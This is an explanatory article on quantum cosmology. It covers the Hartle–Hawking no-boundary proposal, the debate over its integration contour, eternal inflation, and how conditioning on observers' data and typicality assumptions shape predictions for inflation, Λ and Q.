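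Eternal inflation produces a mosaic universe, in which distant regions have different constants of nature. In 2006, Hawking and Hertog argued that such a universe has a very low no-boundary amplitude, because the fields must vary between regions and this raises the action. They also argued that our observations depend only on our past light cone, the part of spacetime from which signals could have reached us. They therefore called the rest of the mosaic a "redundant theoretical construction" and excluded it by Ockham's razor. They replaced it with a set of alternative universes, each more or less uniform.

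Supporters of eternal inflation can answer with a version that avoids volume averages. Alexei Starobinsky followed a single observer through an inflating universe and treated the quantum fluctuations as random kicks to the field. Maldacena shows that if the potential has a positive minimum, the observer's field settles into a distribution proportional to exp(24π²/V), the same distribution that the no-boundary state gives. Hertog later changed his position, when he and Hartle found in 2013 that conditioning on our data favours histories with eternal inflation.

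Curvature might eventually help decide between the two pictures. According to Maldacena, a universe that tunnels out of an eternally inflating region would more naturally have negative curvature, while the simplest no-boundary universe has positive curvature. Hawking and Hertog knew of the argument that eternal inflation in the landscape predicts negative curvature, and offered their Hawking–Moss universes as a contrast.

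### Whether the state is well defined

All these calculations assume that the no-boundary path integral picks out the saddle points Hawking used. Feldbrugge, Lehners and Turok (2017) argued in *No smooth beginning for spacetime* that it does not. They studied the integral over the lapse, a variable that sets how much time passes between the beginning and the final surface. For a positive cosmological constant, the Euclidean integral is infinite whether the lapse is positive or negative. They therefore worked in ordinary time, where the integral converges, and used Picard–Lefschetz theory to find which saddle points contribute.

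The relevant saddle point was still a four-sphere, but it contributed e^(−12π²/Λ) instead of e^(+12π²/Λ). The reversed sign agrees with a rival proposal by Alexander Vilenkin, in which the universe tunnels into existence from zero size. It favours a high initial potential energy, and so a lot of inflation. But the sign also reverses for the ripples. The usual result is a bell curve centred on zero, which makes large gravitational waves improbable. Feldbrugge and colleagues found an upside-down bell curve, which makes larger waves more probable, so the universe would not be smooth.

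Hartle, Hertog and colleagues replied that one can define the state with a different path, or contour, through the complex values of the lapse. In *The Real No-Boundary Wave Function in Lorentzian Quantum Cosmology* (2017) they obtained a real wave function and recovered the usual bell curve. The critics answered in *No Rescue for the No Boundary Proposal* (2017), which defended starting from ordinary time at greater length and argued that no choice of contour avoids the large ripples.

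*Damped perturbations in the no-boundary state* (2018), the next reply, by Diaz Dorronsoro, Halliwell, Hartle, Hertog and colleagues, used a model in which the universe can stretch by different amounts in different directions. It evaluated the model's path integral exactly, setting one of the two sizes to zero at the beginning and imposing a smoothness condition on the other. Large distortions were strongly damped, as in the original proposal. In *Inconsistencies of the New No-Boundary Proposal* (2018), the critics objected that the new contour had no geometrical meaning because it involved complex-valued elapsed time. They added that it gave very different results for different simplified models of the same physical situation.

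The replies show that a consistent calculation can produce small ripples, but they choose the contour, which the original proposal did not specify. *No smooth spacetime* (2024) still describes the contours as not unique, so it remains ambiguous whether the path integral gives Hartle and Hawking's state or Vilenkin's. Lehners, one of the three critics, has since moved closer to the other side by defending the original probabilities in 2026.

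The conflict with flatness would remain even if the contour were settled in Hawking's favour. In the simple models, the sign that keeps the ripples small also favours little inflation, while Vilenkin's sign does the reverse. *Bounding field excursions along null geodesics with applications to cosmology* (2025) notes that Vilenkin and Masaki Yamada claim to escape this choice by adding a boundary term to the action. Maldacena replies that such proposals treat the beginning as a special point, so the resulting geometry is no longer a no-boundary one.

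### Proposals in 2026

In recent papers, physicists accept that the traditional calculation conflicts with observation but disagree about what to change. Abdalla and colleagues change the rule for turning amplitudes into probabilities. Quantum mechanics requires dividing by the norm of each possible final state, and Hartle and Hawking had assumed these norms were all equal. Calculating the norms from the same path integral removes the preference for little inflation, but only because the no-boundary state then gives no predictions at all. Removing the no-boundary state from each final state would make the final states distinguishable again, but the universe could then no longer be in the no-boundary state.

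Lehners's restriction to connected geometries brings back the preference for little inflation. *Physical Predictions in Closed Quantum Gravity* (2026) suggests a different early history, in which the universe began in a metastable valley above the point where inflation ends, then tunnelled out through a bubble in which the field rolled slowly down. This would provide enough inflation, but only if the landscape has a suitable valley.

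In *Inflation and topology from the no-boundary state*, Godet (2026) models space as a three-dimensional torus instead of the three-dimensional sphere that most calculations assume. In a torus, a traveller who goes far enough in certain directions returns to the start. Godet added up a family of geometries that end on this torus. The resulting state favours a large universe with at least about 250 e-folds of inflation, far more than observations require. In Hawking's terms, the torus would be one of the conditions on the present surface, but unlike the three large dimensions, it has not been measured.

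## The observer's role in the later theory

In his lecture, Hawking went beyond a method for calculating probabilities. He said that the histories of the universe "depend on what is being measured" and denied that the universe has an objective history independent of observers. Three years later, Hawking and Hertog wrote that the histories "depend on the precise question asked".

On the mildest reading, this is ordinary inference about the past. A geologist who finds fossil shells on a mountain infers that the rock was once under the sea. She may revise that conclusion if she finds more fossils, but the rock's history stays the same. Similarly, different conditions β make different pasts probable. Hawking and Hertog's 2006 explanation fits this reading, since they equated the question asked with "the set of constraints that one imposes".

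Quantum theory also requires a choice of which histories to describe. If a photon's paths through two slits interfere, the probabilities for the two slits do not add up correctly, so the theory gives no probability that it went through the left one. Physicists have to group histories coarsely enough for the interference between groups to be negligible. Several groupings may be possible. Hartle and Hertog (2016), in *One Bubble to Rule Them All*, compare describing the Moon by the position of its centre with describing it atom by atom. On this reading, the question a physicist asks determines which features of the universe the histories include, but asking it does not affect the universe.

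The boldest reading, that present observations help to shape the past, goes beyond the calculations, which contain no such influence. Hawking's remark that the histories "don't have an independent existence" suggests this reading, and Hertog has since written of observation today as if it fixed the outcome of the big bang retroactively. In 2013, however, Hartle and Hertog wrote that observers have a negligible effect on how any single classical history evolves. Including observers changes only the probabilities of what they will see. The papers therefore support the readings about inference and description. The calculations do not settle whether there was a definite past before anyone asked about it, because that depends on how one interprets quantum theory.

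### Physical laws with a history

According to Live Science's *Physics itself disappears*, Hawking told Hertog in 2002 that *A Brief History of Time* was wrong because its theory predicted a barren universe. Hertog's 2023 book *On the Origin of Time* describes the theory they developed in response, a theory that extends the top-down view from histories to the laws of physics. In a passage quoted in Publishers Weekly's review, Hertog says that he and Hawking came to see the big bang as "the origin of physical laws". He compares the process to Darwinian evolution, with random variation followed by selection. The CERN Courier reviewer describes the result as a chain of frozen accidents, like the evolutionary tree of species, that one can understand only by looking backwards.

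The earlier work partly supports the claim that physical laws evolve. If a quantum accident in the early universe determined the shape of the internal space, the laws we measure in laboratories have a history. But the 2006 calculations still need a fixed action and a fixed quantum state to assign probabilities to the internal spaces, so they do not show that all laws evolve. The comparison with Darwin is also loose. Organisms pass on their traits, and successful traits spread, whereas in top-down cosmology the selection comes from the conditions a physicist imposes.

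Savan Kharel, a theoretical physicist at the University of Chicago, admired the explanations in Hertog's book but thought Hertog overstated his idea's importance by comparing it to the Copernican revolution. In *A timely retrospective* (2023), Kharel called the theory speculative, though he sympathised with Hertog's wish to unite the laws of evolution, the boundary conditions and the observations. Hawking and Hertog's theory unites these only in part, because the observations still enter separately, as β.

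### Requiring our data to occur at least once

In later papers the observer became part of the calculation. In *The No-Boundary Measure in the Regime of Eternal Inflation* (2010), Hartle, Hawking and Hertog treated observers as physical systems described by their data D. D has a small probability p of occurring in any one Hubble volume, a region about as large as the part of the universe we can see. We know for certain only that D occurs at least once.

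The probability that D is absent from one region is 1 − p. If a universe has N similar regions and D occurs independently in each, the probability that it is absent from all of them is (1 − p)^N. The probability that it occurs somewhere is therefore

P(at least one D) = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

A top-down calculation multiplies the no-boundary probability of each history by this factor, then rescales the results to add up to one. When pN is much less than 1, the factor is close to pN, so doubling the number of regions doubles the weight. When pN is much greater than 1, the factor is almost 1, and more regions make almost no difference.

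Each e-fold of inflation multiplies the volume by e³, so n e-folds produce roughly N = e^(3n) regions. For an illustrative p of 10⁻²⁰, the factor rises steeply and then levels off:

| E-folds of inflation, n | Regions, N | Probability that D occurs at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 × 10¹³ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 15 | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ | 0.29 |
| 20 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Nearly 1 |

Going from 10 to 20 e-folds multiplies the weight by about ten million, which is far too little to overcome the no-boundary state's bias toward short inflation. In the simple potential discussed earlier, that bias can be a factor as large as e^(10¹²), so very large universes are favored only if p is smaller than about e^(−10¹²).

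Hartle and Hertog's data, D, could have a probability p as low as e^(−10¹²), which corresponds to about 180 gigabytes of random detail. In 2013 they included in D the Earth's surface features, living things and individual people, and a full description of the Earth's surface would contain far more than 180 gigabytes. They could not calculate p, but did not need its exact value as long as D was rare in small universes and common in large ones.

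The most probable past therefore depends on how much detail D contains. In *Black Holes, Gravitational Waves and Space-Time Singularities (Lemaître Conference 2024)*, Bianchi, Cacciatori and colleagues (2026) report a newer calculation in which Hertog represents the observer by the information in a temperature map of the microwave background. When the observational situation is detailed enough, the dominant history switches abruptly from one with little inflation to one that begins deep in the regime of eternal inflation.

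Abdalla and colleagues argue that anthropic conditioning cannot rescue a theory whose probabilities so strongly favour universes unlike ours. This objection holds for conditioning on facts such as the existence of galaxies, unless those facts are extraordinarily improbable. It is less decisive against conditioning on a complete description of the Earth, though it would be odd if details with no apparent connection to inflation determined how long inflation lasted. A defender can reply that one should use all the data, and that very improbable data are more likely to occur somewhere in a larger universe.

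### The return of eternal inflation

When Hawking and Hertog set eternal inflation aside in 2006, they thought a top-down calculation was unlikely to produce weighting by volume. The 2010 formula does produce it when our data are rare. In *Local Observation in Eternal Inflation* (2011), Hartle, Hawking and Hertog found that significant contributions come only from parts of the landscape that allow eternal inflation. Among these, the no-boundary state still gives lower energies higher probability, so the history that leaves eternal inflation at the lowest potential energy dominates.

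Hawking and his collaborators did not change their view of the regions we cannot see. They called the mosaic of distant universes "metaphysics" and summed over everything outside our past light cone. This avoids a problem for advocates of eternal inflation, who try to count observers in infinitely many regions and get answers that depend on where they stop counting. The later theory instead uses the probability that our observations occur at least once, which never exceeds 1, even in an infinite universe.

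Hartle and Hertog illustrated the advantage in 2016 with a universe made of boxes. Each box has a 3% chance of being a habitable bubble of type A and a 1% chance of being type B, and otherwise contains no observers. Both habitable types are certain to contain a copy of us. The probability that we see type A is then 0.03/(0.03 + 0.01), or 75%, however many boxes there are. A full list of what every box contains becomes less probable as the number of boxes grows, but predicting what we will see doesn't require that list.

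The approach also produced possible tests. In a universe small enough for our data to be rare, ripples that increase its volume get extra weight, which slightly distorts their usual bell-curve distribution. This distortion does not occur in a very large universe. In 2011, Hartle and colleagues also predicted that, for one simple landscape, the strength of gravitational waves relative to density variations would be about 10%. Later measurements put this ratio below about 4%, which counts against that landscape but does not rule out the general method, because other landscapes give different ratios.

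In *A Smooth Exit from Eternal Inflation?* (2018), Hawking and Hertog moved partway back towards their earlier position. They described the end of eternal inflation using a theory without gravity, defined on the surface where it ends. In simplified models, surfaces far from a smooth sphere had low amplitudes. They conjectured that eternal inflation produces a finite and fairly smooth universe instead of an infinite fractal one. This is compatible with conditioning on D, since a finite universe can still be large enough to make our data common.

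### Predicting Λ and the density variations

Hartle and Hertog applied the method in 2013 to a landscape in which both Λ and Q vary, where Q is the size of the early density variations from which galaxies grew. Weinberg's argument works well when only Λ varies but less well when Q also varies, because stronger density variations allow galaxies to form despite a larger Λ. If every pair of values is equally probable beforehand, the most probable Λ is about 10⁻¹¹⁹ in Planck units, about ten thousand times the observed value of about 10⁻¹²³.

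The no-boundary state gives a different prior. Requiring that D occur somewhere selects eternal inflation, and the prior is then nearly flat in Λ over the relevant range but rises steeply as Q falls, roughly as exp(c/Q²) for a positive constant c. Hartle and Hertog multiplied this prior by the fraction of matter that would have formed galaxies by about 11 billion years after the Big Bang. Galaxies would not have formed in time if Q were below about 10⁻⁵, so the prior favours a Q close to that limit, which is also close to the observed value. With Q effectively fixed, Weinberg's argument works again and gives a Λ of about 10⁻¹²³.

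This result depends on requiring the universe to have its present age. Without this condition, galaxies can form later from weaker variations, and the favoured values fall to about 10⁻⁶ for Q and 10⁻¹²⁷ for Λ. If the requirement that stars form were also dropped, Q would fall to about 10⁻¹⁰. The existence of life alone therefore does not explain the observed Q in this model. The prior is very steep, whereas Hawking had inferred in 2003 that it was fairly flat. The age condition keeps Q from falling to the bottom of the range compatible with life.

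Hartle and Hertog concluded that anthropic selection is an "inevitable part of the calculation" when one treats observers as physical systems and asks what they will observe. But they cautioned that the model was too simple for its rough agreement with observation to count as their main result. They had no evidence that only the no-boundary state could produce that agreement.

### Which copy of the data is ours

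A theory of the universe's quantum state gives the probability of each history. If a history contains many copies of our data, D, the theory does not determine which copy is ours. Suppose 100 regions contain exact copies of D, and tomorrow's measurement will give one result in 90 of them and another in the remaining 10. To predict the first result with 90% probability, we have to assume that we are equally likely to be any of the copies. This is called a typicality assumption, and a different assumption would give a different prediction.

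Hartle, Hawking and Hertog assumed typicality in 2010. If a universe has n copies of our data, each has a probability 1/n of being ours. These probabilities add up to one, so n drops out of the result, leaving the factor 1 − (1 − p)^N. This happens because every region in a given history has the same values of the quantities they wanted to predict. In the 2013 model, Λ and Q were also taken to be the same throughout each history, so typicality had little effect on its predictions. But the model did include the assumption that we are not Boltzmann brains, which are copies of our data that form by random fluctuation instead of through ordinary evolution.

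Weinstein (2005), in *Anthropic reasoning and typicality in multiverse cosmology and string theory*, argued that conditioning in enough detail makes typicality unnecessary. He imagined a multiverse in which most observers are Aliens and only a few kinds of universe contain Humans. Our universe is typical of those with Humans but not of those with observers in general, so how we judge the theory depends on which group we choose. He preferred to condition on as much as we know about ourselves. A theory then predicts what we see as long as it gives our universe a nonzero probability, although Weinstein accepted that this does not confirm the theory.

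Azhar objected that it is unclear whom such a description picks out, since any practical calculation can include only a small part of what we know. Suppose, in his dark matter example, that there are two kinds of dark matter and that the probability of each kind's density rises as the square of that density. A mixture of 95% and 5% is then about 4% as probable as equal shares, so someone who does not assume that we see a typical outcome might still expect one kind to dominate.

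In this example, typicality means seeing something close to the most probable outcome, which differs from being equally likely to be any copy. The 100 regions are a more direct reply to Weinstein. They all share all our data, so we cannot identify which region is ours by conditioning on more of it.

Assuming typicality also makes theories harder to test. Azhar (2016), in *Three Aspects of Typicality in Multiverse Cosmology*, found that different combinations of assumptions can predict the same observation. In his simple models, top-down conditioning with typicality predicts several important kinds of dark matter, but bottom-up reasoning without typicality can predict this too, so finding several kinds would not show which combination was right. Hartle and Hertog accept that observations test the typicality assumption together with the theory. Separating the two requires further observations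 or independent reasons to prefer one combination.

### Observers in closed universes

Recent work on quantum gravity gives another reason to include observers. Several arguments suggest that a closed universe, one with finite space and no edge, has only one possible quantum state, which would leave a theory no alternatives to assign probabilities to. In *Quantum mechanics and observers for gravity in a closed universe*, Harlow, Usatyuk and Zhao (2025) took this result to mean that nobody can observe such a universe from outside. They recovered ordinary quantum mechanics to a good approximation by treating an observer inside the universe as a separate system entangled with the rest. The number of states available to the observer grows exponentially with the observer's entropy, a measure of how many internal arrangements it can have. For a human, the errors in this approximation would be about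 e^(−10²⁴).

They called conditioning "essential in quantum cosmology". Even if the universe is in the no-boundary state, an observer learns facts that narrow the possibilities. This is why scientists in Europe and Asia agree on the pattern of the microwave background, although it began as random quantum fluctuations. The reasoning is close to Hawking's, but conditioning is now also needed to make the theory's predictions meaningful. The observer needs enough entropy to record results, but need not be alive.

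In *The gravitational path integral from an observer's point of view* (2025), Abdalla and colleagues also found that including an observer gives a closed universe many possible states. Including one can change the probabilities as well. *Sphere amplitudes and observing the universe's size* (2025) examines a simplified model of gravity in which the usual no-boundary geometry drops out, because an observer's path through spacetime would have nowhere to end smoothly. The remaining geometries favour neither small nor large universes. Hartle and Hertog's method instead keeps the original no-boundary probabilities and multiplies them by the chance that our data occur.

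The difference depends partly on whether observers can arise within the theory. The flat distribution of sizes assumes that they cannot appear spontaneously. Harlow (2026), in *Observers, α-parameters, and the Hartle-Hawking state*, considered theories in which they can. In these theories, the most probable route from one state of the universe to another may be for the first universe to disappear and a new one to appear. Hawking used this process to argue that the present does not depend on an initial state. Harlow applied it to a landscape with two valleys that can both support observers, one where Λ is negative and one where it is positive. Harlow argued that an observer would almost certainly be in the positive valley, even when the boundary conditions describe an observer in the negative one.
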